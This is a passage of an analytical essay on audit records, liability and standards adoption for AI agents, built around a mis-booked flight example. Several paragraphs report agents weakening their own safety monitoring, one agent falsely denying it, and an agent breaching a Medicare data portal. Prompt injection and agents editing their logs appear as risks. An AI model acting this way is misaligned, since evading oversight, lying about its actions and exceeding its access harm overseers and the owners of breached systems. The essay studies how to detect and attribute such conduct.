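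Someone still has to compare the roots, and a traveller and an airline have little reason to contact each other before something goes wrong. Their agents could exchange the latest roots whenever they do business, which would take a few hundred bytes. That would catch a log operator that showed different histories to companies that trade with each other. The check would be much less reliable if the operator also ran one of the agents.

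## Accountability records

A transparency log can prove that a record hasn't changed, but it can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. Suppose the traveller asks for a cheap, cancellable flight to Lisbon and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket instead. The airline's log might record this only as "14:31:07, payment of $1,380 executed, ticket issued."

That line is accurate, but it won't get her a refund because it leaves out what she asked for, what permission her assistant passed on and which agent chose business class. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. But identifying the agent does little to establish who is liable unless someone can connect it to a request and a permission.

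Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing tools each capture only one aspect of what happened:

- A system log covers events inside one company, such as the payment.
- A tracing system tags all the messages that one request sets off, so that engineers can find the one that failed. The usual web format for these tags has no place for who gave permission.
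- An authorisation server can list the tokens it issued, but not what an agent did with them.

To resolve the traveller's complaint, someone would have to match all of these by hand across three companies that use different reference numbers and have little reason to help each other.

### How the proposed audit architecture works

Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, have drafted a common way to link such records. In the September 2026 version, it works as follows:

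1. Each party records its own conduct. The traveller's app records what she asked for, the agents record what they did and what they handed over, and the airline records the request as it arrived.
2. Each request carries an "audit context". This contains a trace number that stays the same for the whole job, the number of the event that led to this one, and the identities of the agent and the person it acts for.
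3. A party can add an attestation, which is signed evidence about the system that produced the record.
4. For important actions, the party also registers the record with an outside transparency log, if possible before the record leaves its systems.
5. If someone complains, an auditor gathers the records with the same trace number, puts them in order and compares them.

Nobody has to watch the whole chain as it happens. The records fit together only because every party copied the same numbers.

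The strongest attestations come from hardware. A security chip can hash the software on a server and sign the result, and a verifier compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. This could show that the agency's record came from its normal booking program and not from a script that someone wrote after the complaint, though it wouldn't show that the booking program worked properly. The weakest attestation is a party's signature on its own claim. Kühlewind and Birkholz let companies use attestation, outside logging, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be.

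They propose four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | The traveller asks for a flight |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | Her assistant hires the agency's agent |
| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The airline issues a ticket |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | She approves a higher price |

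An auditor can replay the authorisation transitions to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. This matters for long jobs because permissions can change along the way. A purchasing agent might run for weeks while its owner raises its budget, removes a supplier and later withdraws its permission to buy.

### Which agent departed from the request?

With these records, the traveller's complaint is fairly easy to solve. Suppose the auditor finds the following five under one trace number:

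| No. | Made by | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller's app | Interaction | She asks for an economy seat to Lisbon that she can cancel, for up to $500 |
| 2 | Traveller's app | Authorisation transition | She lets her assistant book within those limits |
| 3 | Her assistant | Delegation | To the agency's agent: economy, cancellable, up to $500 |
| 4 | Agency's agent | Delegation | To the airline's agent: any cabin, any fare type, up to $2,000 |
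| 5 | Airline | Action | It receives the terms in record 4 and issues a non-cancellable business-class ticket for $1,380 |

The assistant passed on exactly what the traveller asked for. The airline sold a ticket that fitted the request it received. The terms widened in record 4, which shows that the agency's agent departed from the request. The agency had her card on file, so her $500 limit didn't stop the charge.

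If the agency replies that she agreed to an upgrade, there should be another authorisation transition showing her approval, and the agency can reasonably be expected to produce it.

If record 3 instead allowed any cabin, her own assistant would be at fault. If record 4 asked for a cancellable economy seat and the airline still issued business class, the airline's agent would be at fault. But in Kühlewind and Birkholz's version of the example, the user asks only for "a cheap flight", and a business-class seat might be the cheapest one left on the day she wants to travel. The records would then contain her vague instruction but not what she meant by it.

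The records also show where the terms changed but not necessarily why. The agency's agent may have used poorly chosen default settings, obeyed a prompt injection on a web page, or steered her towards a seat that paid a higher commission. To distinguish these causes, an auditor would need to know what the agent read before it acted.

Finding the fault does not settle who pays, either. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether a credential that overstates an agent's permission could itself bind the person the agent acts for. If a court decided that it could, the traveller might have to pay the airline and then recover the money from the agency.

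### Missing and false records

Suppose the agency keeps no records, so number 4 is missing. The assistant's record shows a request to the agency for a cancellable economy seat, and the airline's record shows a request from the agency for any seat. Because only the agency handled the request between them, it can't easily hide that the terms changed there, although it can hide its reasons. If the airline kept no records either, the traveller could show that her assistant passed on the right terms, but not which of the other two agents changed them.

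This reasoning depends on signed requests. Without them, the airline could have invented the agency's request, and the agency could alter its copy of record 3 so that the assistant appears to have asked for any cabin. The assistant's operator could also later write a stricter request than the one it sent. A signed acknowledgement from the agency, with a hash of the request it received, would settle which version was sent.

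Outside logging stops a company from rewriting its records after a complaint, but it can't correct a record that was false from the start, such as the guesthouse's claim about closed rooms. Kühlewind and Birkholz also concede that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators that all collude.

The chain can also break when everyone is honest. In a reply to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, the engineer Sweeney (2026) raised the problem of steps that use browser cookies or API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) instead of OAuth. If the agency's agent used the airline's website through an employee's login, the airline's record might not contain a trace number. The auditor would then have to match the purchase by time and price, which gets harder when thousands of agents are buying similar tickets.

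An agent's record of itself can help engineers find a bug, but it is poor evidence in a dispute. The agent's operator controls the record and has money at stake, and the agent may give a false account without anyone telling it to. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

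An agent that can weaken its own monitoring may also be able to edit its logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore call for an auditing service that is separate from the agent and signs records with its own key. As a less demanding option, they allow the agent's host to do the recording, but then the operator must register the records outside the company to guard against collusion.

Agents could also send each other copies of their records over the connection they already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust than an independent store. It would still be much better than each company keeping only its own version, because the agency would find it hard to rewrite a record if the airline already had a signed copy.

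### The proposal's path at the IETF

Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF in May 2026 for a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. They expected about 100 people to attend and hoped the session would lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

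Overlap with existing work is a plausible concern. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati commented in May that the plan seemed to overlap quite a lot with groups such as WIMSE and OAuth. The proponents' request lists six groups working on related technology. They can fairly answer that none of those groups is responsible for linking a user's instruction to the action that follows, and that their draft reuses the other groups' standards.

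The session went ahead at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. The agenda barred presentations of particular solutions. Speakers covered consumer uses, uses in companies' cloud systems, and the auditing of audio and text, followed by half an hour on what a working group should do. According to the agenda, the chairs would then ask the attendees questions. By early December, the IETF appears not to have decided to form a working group.

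Companies have nothing finished to adopt. The September draft has no formal standing, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three things as future work: the record formats, the method of passing on the audit context, and a way for auditors to search the records.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

Some companies will have to keep logs whatever the IETF does. The EU's AI Act imposes duties, including logging, for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses like these and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

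| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design high-risk systems to log events automatically | Companies that provide them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Companies that provide or use them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Companies that provide high-risk systems | In effect, the same dates |
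| Report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models without undue delay | Companies that provide the models | August 2025; the Commission can enforce this from August 2026 |

The 15-day limit falls to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties would do little to help the traveller. Booking flights isn't a high-risk use under the Act, so the Act doesn't require her assistant's operator to keep logs. Even for high-risk systems, it doesn't require a company to link its logs to another company's, which is necessary for a chain of agents.

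California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover most mistakes by agents.

Financial rules come closer. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the EU's payment services directive require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. US regulators have even required a shared record of stock orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

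### The "legal attribution gap"

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, argues that better technical records won't be enough. It lists six questions that the law must be able to answer about every act of an agent, and uses the term "legal attribution gap" for the lack of answers as fast as agents act. The right-hand column shows how far records like Kühlewind and Birkholz's could help.

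| Legal question | What audit records could contribute |
|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | A name or number, if someone checked the person's identity |
| Did that person have authority, and did it pass to the agent? | The grants, but not whether the person had the right to make them |
| Did the person have legal capacity, for instance as an adult? | Nothing, unless a credential covers it |
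| What rights and obligations follow? | The agreed terms, which a court must interpret |
| Can anyone enforce them? | Evidence, but no defendant within reach and no assets |
| Who is liable, and for how much? | Facts about fault and loss, but no rule for dividing the loss |

The paper's deeper argument is that the law does not deter agents as it deters people, because the legal "loop" between a penalty and later behavior stays open. An adult who breaks the law suffers the penalty, remembers it and behaves differently next time. A child's parents can supervise and correct the child. A company acts through people who can lose their jobs or be fined. An agent has no assets or body of its own, and a penalty on its operator arrives after the agent has acted many more times.

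The paper explains well why punishing an agent makes no sense, but it underrates what punishing an operator can do. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes can withdraw the agent, restrict its permissions or replace the model, much as a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes. The paper is right that this takes time and that a company can't supervise every action.

Courts and tribunals have also already attributed some automated actions to companies. The paper discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false statements by its chatbot. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "remarkable". In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to trades that its algorithm had made, even though no person had approved them individually. Each case involved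 one automated system with a known owner. Attribution is harder when a chain of agents comes from several companies, and the paper is more persuasive about such cases.

The proposed remedy is a register in which every AI system belongs to an identified person or company. Software would check each of an agent's acts against machine-readable contracts and laws before the act took effect. An owner could also withdraw an agent's legal authority. The paper suggests that the system would help companies insure themselves, because strict liability for everything an agent does could otherwise make the risk unmanageable.

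Some of this is attractive, especially for agents that move money or operate machinery. But the scheme depends on nearly everyone joining, and the paper leaves two large gaps: it lists participants outside the system among its limits and practical testing among its open questions. A traveller who wants a refund needs reliable evidence and a company she can pursue, and she can wait a few weeks for a legal ruling instead of getting one in milliseconds.

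### What shared records would have changed for OpenAI

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a harder test of accountability records than a wrong ticket. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the most serious, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

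Audit records wouldn't have prevented the breach, since Kühlewind and Birkholz designed them to reconstruct events afterwards. Whether they would have shortened the delay depends on its cause. If OpenAI overlooked the breach for weeks, an independent record of its agents' actions could have exposed it sooner, provided someone checked the record. If OpenAI knew early and was slow to report it, better records would have changed little, and a duty to warn the victim would have helped more.

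Existing reporting duties don't fit this situation well. The AI Act and the California law require reports to regulators, not to the owner of the system an agent broke into. Data-breach laws, such as Australia's Privacy Act, usually put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, but that organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

Signed requests might have let the Australian government detect the breach on its own. If the portal's logs had contained OpenAI's signature and a trace number, officials who noticed strange activity would have known whom to call. An agent breaking into a system has no reason to identify itself, so the operator would have to add the signature at a gateway that handles all of the agent's traffic and that the agent can't change. Even then, an agent that found another route to the internet would leave no signature.

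Shared records would probably have helped most by letting outsiders check more of OpenAI's account. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. With matching records from the portal, Australian officials could have confirmed for themselves what the agent read or copied. If OpenAI also had to register each incident in a public log on discovering it, even if only as a hash, anyone could compare the number registered with the 19 it published. OpenAI could still fail to register an incident, but that would clearly break the rule.

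A court may soon have to examine similar evidence. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The court can order OpenAI to hand over only records that exist.

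### The cost of keeping records

Storage is a bigger problem for complete histories than for basic records. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record takes up about 500 bytes. An agent that performed 1,000 actions a minute would produce about 130 gigabytes of these records in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Adding a 960-byte proof from a transparency log to each record would bring the total to nearly 400 gigabytes. But if the operator also saved 100 kilobytes of text for each action, such as the pages the agent read, six months of records would take up about 26 terabytes. An operator with a million busy agents would have to be selective about what it saved.

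Business secrecy is likely to cause more resistance. A trace number and a list of earlier agents can reveal to an airline which agencies and wholesalers work together, and roughly how large each job is. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and scout for weaknesses. A company could replace its part of the chain with a meaningless code and keep the key. This would keep its suppliers secret, but an auditor would need the company's cooperation to read the chain, even if the company were the one under investigation.

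The loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to justify, because the records cover every customer and only a few will ever have a dispute. Trace numbers also add to the linking problem that Flanagan sees in agent IDs, since data brokers can use them to link records just as auditors can.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. The public log could hold only a hash of the conversation, while the operator keeps the text. Each service could see a different identifier for the same user, or receive an identifier that only a chosen auditor can decrypt. These measures help, but even a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. Predictable text can also be guessed from its hash. Someone who suspects that a record contains one of a few hundred flights can hash each possibility and look for a match, unless the operator added a secret random value to the text before hashing it.

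The operator should be able to delete the text after the period for complaints has passed, even though the hash stays in the log. A six-month period might suit a flight booked in March for May, but not one booked a year ahead.

The companies most likely to be at fault have the least reason to keep records. Contracts could change that by treating a missing record as evidence against the company that should have kept it. The agency would then lose the dispute over the $1,380 ticket if it couldn't produce its delegation record. An honest small company could also lose a dispute if a server failure destroyed its records, so such contracts should let it rely on a copy held by someone else.

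## What past standards battles show

A contract can penalise the agency for a missing delegation record only if both sides agree on the record's format. No standard format exists yet, and several schemes are competing to identify agents and handle their payments. Computer networks, online shops and stock markets all went through a similar period of competing standards, and the better design often lost.

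### Why a worse standard can win

A kettle works equally well however many other people own one, but a protocol becomes more useful with every party that adopts it. Economists call this a network effect. In its simplest form, a standard with *N* users is worth

*V* = *q* + *kN*

to a newcomer, where *q* is the quality of the standard itself and *k* is the benefit from each existing user. Suppose each user adds 0.1:

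| | Quality | Users | Benefit from users | Value to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 10 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Standard B | 12 | 20 | 2 | 14 |

The newcomer chooses A, the worse standard. B's advantage in quality is worth 2, the same as 20 extra users, so newcomers choose A whenever it leads by more than 20 users. Each newcomer adds to that lead and gives the next one a stronger reason to choose A, which is called tipping. If A led by only 15, newcomers would choose B and A's lead would shrink, so a few early customers can decide which standard wins.

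Each additional user may also add less benefit as a network grows. In a survey of this research, Gandal gives a common formula that raises *N* to a power of at most 1. If the benefit is the square root of *N* and the qualities stay the same, A needs a lead of more than 44 users when B has 100, and more than 404 when B has 10,000. Quality then matters for longer as the networks grow, but at the larger size a lead of just over 4% is still enough.

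Newcomers also care about how large a network will become. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) showed that a network can become large because people expect it to. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while smaller rivals want it. The example shows why. If A and B could exchange messages, a newcomer to either would reach all 70 users, and B would win by 19 to 17. In *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994), Katz and Shapiro extended the analysis to products that people use together, such as computers and software. Agent payments have this structure, because shops want the protocol that agents use and agents want the one that shops accept.

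An industry doesn't always get stuck with a worse standard. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information would all move to a better one. If firms are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all wait, an outcome called "excess inertia". Suppose standard A has 50 users and standard B has none. If all 50 moved together, each user's benefit would rise from 15 to 17, but the first to move alone would see it drop to about 12.

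*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) describes the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the users of the old one. It also examines how companies can exploit these effects by announcing products early, which may help explain some of the many announcements of agent protocols that have few users.

Farrell and Klemperer add in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first and sensitive to random events, but later tips towards monopoly. Shapiro and Varian's *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999) lists seven assets that help a company win, including existing users, patents, an early start and a good reputation. These assets are characteristics of the company more than of its standard.

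### The Internet against OSI

In the late 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data, and IBM and the national telephone monopolies hoped to control the networks that would connect them. Computer companies in Britain, France and the United States backed an alternative called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which they developed through the International Organization for Standardization. OSI was meant to cover everything from cables to email. The Internet's protocols, TCP/IP, were less comprehensive and came from a small group of researchers funded by the US Defense Department.

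By the mid-1980s, OSI looked certain to win. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost every government opposed adopting the Internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, ordered its agencies to buy OSI products. Enforcement began in August 1990, according to *GOSIP overview*, an Energy Department report.

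OSI's biggest problem was that it took too long. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes committees open to any interested party, where IBM's delegates steered disputes to suit the company. When computer and telephone engineers couldn't agree on how data should travel, they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Companies also had to buy the specifications on paper, one copy at a time.

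TCP/IP was free, and the US government had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to the article, the engineer Chiappa (2013) adds that the Internet's head start in users was "really a Big Deal". This is the same network effect as in the example with standards A and B.

Official purchasing rules couldn't make up for this. A federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement that agencies specify OSI, less than five years after it took effect.

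TCP/IP had a mandate too, so its success wasn't simply a victory of the market over bureaucracy. On 1 January 1983, the Defense Department's research agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection. The mandate covered one network, which the agency controlled, and working TCP/IP software already existed.

TCP/IP then became hard to replace too. In 1992 the Internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol to fix problems with addresses and routing, and the engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to bias against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on the Internet engineers' steering group at the time, disputes this in *OSI*, another reply on the mailing list. He says the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it prematurely. The eventual replacement, IPv6, dates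 from 1996 but carried only about 1% of Internet traffic in 2013.

### SSL against SET

In the mid-1990s, many people were afraid to type a card number into a website. Netscape's browser included SSL, the forerunner of the protocol that secures HTTPS today. SSL encrypted the connection and checked the website's certificate. It didn't show that the shopper owned the card, and the shop still received the number.

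Visa and Mastercard wanted more. Their Secure Electronic Transaction standard (SET), published in 1997, gave the shopper a certificate and a digital wallet that created a "dual signature":

1. The wallet computes one hash of the order and another of the payment details.
2. It joins the two hashes, hashes the result and signs it.
3. The shop receives the order and the hash of the payment details. The bank receives the payment details and the hash of the order.
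4. Each computes the missing hash from what it received, combines it with the other one and checks the signature.

The shop could confirm the customer's approval of the order without seeing her card number, and the bank could confirm the payment without seeing what she had bought. AP2's separate mandates for the checkout and the payment do much the same job almost thirty years later.

SET was better designed than Netscape's SSL for proving consent, but its specification was nearly a thousand pages long, and shoppers, shops and banks all had to install something new. With SSL, shoppers needed only the browser they already had. The law already capped their losses from card fraud, so the considerable trouble of adopting SET would mainly have protected banks and shops. SSL became the normal way to protect online purchases.

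Visa introduced a simpler replacement for SET, 3-D Secure, in 2001. The shopper's bank asked her to confirm the purchase, usually with a password at first, and a shop that used the system could shift many fraud losses to the bank. Use remained uneven until European law required stronger identity checks for online payments. The rules took effect in September 2019, more than twenty years after SET, though many countries delayed enforcement.

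x402 has some of SSL's advantages over AP2. A seller can add it without asking the buyer's bank to change anything, and it leaves proof of the user's consent to someone else. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the buyer needs stablecoins, whereas SSL worked with the cards that shoppers already carried.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a very simple standard. A browser added one short line to each request, asking the website not to track the user across other sites. Researchers proposed it in 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission supported the idea in 2010, and Firefox offered it from 2011. The companies that had to comply stood to lose revenue from targeted advertising.

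In February 2012 the main US advertising alliance promised to honour Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user, if users turned it on themselves. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that it no longer expressed a choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore signals from that browser. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium argued for years about what counted as tracking. The consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use it to help recognise a browser.

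A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically very similar, but California requires many businesses to treat it as a legal request not to sell the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay the state $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring such signals. Compliance is still incomplete, but companies that ignore the signal now risk penalties. Legal enforcement also matters for any signal meant to keep agents off a site, since operators that profit from ignoring it are the least likely to comply voluntarily.

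### Certificate Transparency

In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not disclose it for weeks. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, and it went bankrupt in September.

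The breach showed that any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website, and that the website's owner had no reliable way to find out. Google's engineers proposed that authorities enter certificates in public transparency logs, and the IETF published their design in 2013.

Google then used Chrome to enforce logging. In 2015 the browser began requiring proof of logging for certificates that displayed a company's name. Later that year, Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued test certificates for domains without their owners' permission, and told it to log all its new certificates from June 2016. On 30 April 2018, Chrome began requiring proof for every newly issued certificate. Apple introduced a similar rule that October, and Firefox followed in 2025.

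A certificate authority could hardly refuse, because its customers would have lost most of their visitors. This leverage also gave Google considerable influence over the logs. Until 2022, Chrome's policy generally required proof from at least one log that Google ran. The system made certificate authorities more accountable, but website owners had little say in how the browser makers ran it.

### The legal entity identifier

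When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, banks and regulators struggled to work out how much its many subsidiaries owed and to whom. Databases identified companies in different ways, and subsidiaries often had similar names. Any bank could clean up its own records, but a shared identification number for each company would be useful only if other banks adopted it too.

Regulators provided the push that had been missing. In June 2012, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed a global system that would give each company a 20-character legal entity identifier (LEI) and list its official name and address in a public database. A company pays an approved issuer, which checks the details against sources such as an official business register and publishes the entry. A non-profit foundation established in 2014 oversees the issuers.

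Adoption increased sharply when the LEI became a condition of doing business. From 3 January 2018, EU market rules required trading firms to obtain an LEI from most corporate clients before trading for them. The number of LEIs roughly doubled during 2017, to about a million. Still, so many clients lacked one that the EU's markets regulator allowed a six-month workaround.

Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) are still most common where rules require them. A bank that trades bonds needs one, but a family guesthouse in Lisbon probably doesn't have one. Companies have to renew their LEIs every year, and many let them lapse when they no longer need them. The Agent Name Service's optional LEI would therefore be more useful for checking a $50,000 invoice from a large supplier than for checking the guesthouse.

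### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the closest precedent for shared records of agents' actions. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. Crenshaw (2023), a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalls in *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment* that investigators had to combine data from many sources on more than 19 billion traded shares.

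The Consolidated Audit Trail records an order from the time a customer places it until a broker carries it out or cancels it. Each firm gives the order its own number and reports how it handled the order. When one firm passes the order to another, a central database links their numbers into a chain and assigns an ID to the complete history. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed audit records would also connect events across companies, but without a central database.

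| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail 20 days after the flash crash |
| July 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges to design it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
| November 2017 | The exchanges miss the first reporting deadline |
| February 2019 | The exchanges announce a new builder |
| July 2024 | The exchanges report that the system is complete |
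| November 2026 | The SEC proposes taking control |

Much of the delay came after the SEC had approved a plan. The SEC's chairman refused to extend the 2017 deadline, and ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018) reports that the exchanges and their contractor, Thesys, then missed new deadlines they had set themselves. According to *CAT*, published by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, the job then went to FINRA, a self-regulatory body for US brokers.

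Costs also grew. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares an original estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of more than $248 million. Higher trading volume may explain most of the overrun. The plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system handled 154 trillion in 2024. On those figures, the cost per million records works out to about $3.80 under the original estimate and $1.60 under the 2025 budget.

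Volume is only part of the explanation. The SEC relaxed some requirements in 2025, and the 2026 budget fell to $156 million. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames flaws in the system's funding and governance. SIFMA's members help pay for the system, so they have an interest in that argument, but the savings suggest its managers could have controlled costs sooner. Forecasting agent activity is likely to be even harder, because an operator can start a million more agents in a day.

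The original plan to collect customers' social security numbers, birth dates and addresses caused a separate fight over privacy. The SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers in 2020 and for most names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete old personal details. Regulators can still use a coded ID to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name.

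That compromise hasn't ended the dispute. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that an investigation into leaked SEC case files brought new demands to remove ordinary investors' identifiers. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, calls the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail itself with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the change would save more than $100 million a year. That figure may include earlier cuts, since it is almost two thirds of the system's 2026 budget.

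Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC would take control from 29 exchanges and associations, while firms would continue to report substantially the same data. Most firms would have to keep their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, which is not precise enough to prove the order of trades less than 100 milliseconds apart. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

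The trail works despite these problems. The SEC says no other source lets regulators follow orders across all US stock markets, including canceled orders. That helps investigators detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to mislead others and then cancels them. But regulators had to wait fourteen years after the crash for the system, and it still has no settled owner or source of funding.

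### When working code isn't enough

The histories of TCP/IP and SSL suggest that working code and early users beat a more complete design. For agents, this favours proposals that extend the login tokens, web signatures and card networks already in use. It would be evidence against this view if a new identity system became common between parties with no prior relationship while extensions of OAuth remained rare.

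The mobile phone standard GSM is a counterexample. European phone companies and governments designed a comprehensive digital system before it had any customers, and in 1987 operators in 13 countries committed to deploying it. The first networks opened in 1991, and GSM eventually spread to most of the world. Unlike OSI, it had buyers that had agreed on a deployment date and controlled the networks it would run on. A full agent-payment standard might also succeed if banks and card networks made a similar commitment.

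Parts of a failed standard can also survive. The certificates that secure websites use a format called X.509, which came from the directory standards developed alongside OSI. Likewise, an agent protocol could disappear while its format for permissions remains in use in a rival protocol.

### Who makes accountability worthwhile?

SET and Do Not Track suggest that accountability features spread slowly when the people who must adopt them gain little. Browsers made certificate logs a condition of access, and regulators did the same for LEIs. Sellers that accept x402 payments can't suffer a chargeback, so they have less reason to ask for proof of the user's consent. If they start asking for it without being required to, that would be strong evidence against this pattern.

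Git, the tool that most programmers use to track changes to code, shows that a standard can spread without a mandate. Each saved version has a hash that also covers the previous one, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect a rewritten history. Programmers adopted Git largely because it was fast and made collaboration easier, and they got a reliable history as a by-product. Audit records for agents may therefore spread sooner if they also help engineers find bugs.

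Agent standards would also be easier to roll out than SET. Visa and Mastercard needed millions of shoppers to install a wallet, but an operator can add a signature or a logging function to all its agents in one update. This removes much of the inconvenience, but the operator still has reasons to keep its records private.

### Do crises create registries?

LEIs, certificate logs and the audit trail each followed a crisis, but the crises played a smaller part than that sequence suggests. In Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012), an SEC official says the agency had largely prepared its audit-trail proposal before the flash crash. He calls the timing coincidental, although the crash made the need more obvious.

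The Internet's domain name system was created to solve a maintenance problem, not in response to a crisis. In the early 1980s, one organisation kept a list of every computer's name and address, and other sites copied it. As the network grew, the list became hard to maintain, so engineers designed a system that let different organisations manage their own names. Agent registries could develop for the same reason.

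Changes prompted by a crisis are also slow to arrive. Chrome's general rule came almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach, and the EU's trading rule came more than nine years after Lehman's collapse. AI could speed up the programming, but much of the audit trail's delay came from missed deadlines, and disputes over its funding continue. A serious accident involving agents would probably lead to demands for a registry within weeks. Officials would then look for a design they could use, so people drafting audit formats today have some influence even if few companies adopt their work before then.

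### Agents that speak several protocols

An agent may be able to use several standards, whereas the economic argument assumes that a newcomer must choose one. In the example, a newcomer that adopts B and a translator for A can reach all 70 users. That option is worth 12 + 7 = 19, minus the cost of the translator, compared with 15 for A alone. B is now the better choice if the translator costs less than 4. Agora's agents set up a new message format for about four cents, so translation may often be cheap enough.

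Agents can also rewrite the code that connects them to other systems when a protocol changes. That would reduce the burden on early adopters that Farrell and Saloner described, because moving to a better standard would no longer require months of programming. Banks and airlines would still need time to test the new software.

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, companies could buy network equipment that handled TCP/IP, OSI and several manufacturers' own protocols. This let them put off choosing one protocol, but every extra protocol needed maintenance and trained staff. As TCP/IP became nearly universal, they gradually switched the others off. AI agents could reduce the maintenance work, but each additional protocol would still give attackers another place to look for flaws.

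Trust is also much harder to translate than a message. If software converts a traveller's signed AP2 mandate to another format, her signature no longer matches. The translator can sign the new version itself, but then the guesthouse has to trust the translator. The other format may also be unable to express "refundable only", so the new version could permit more than she did.

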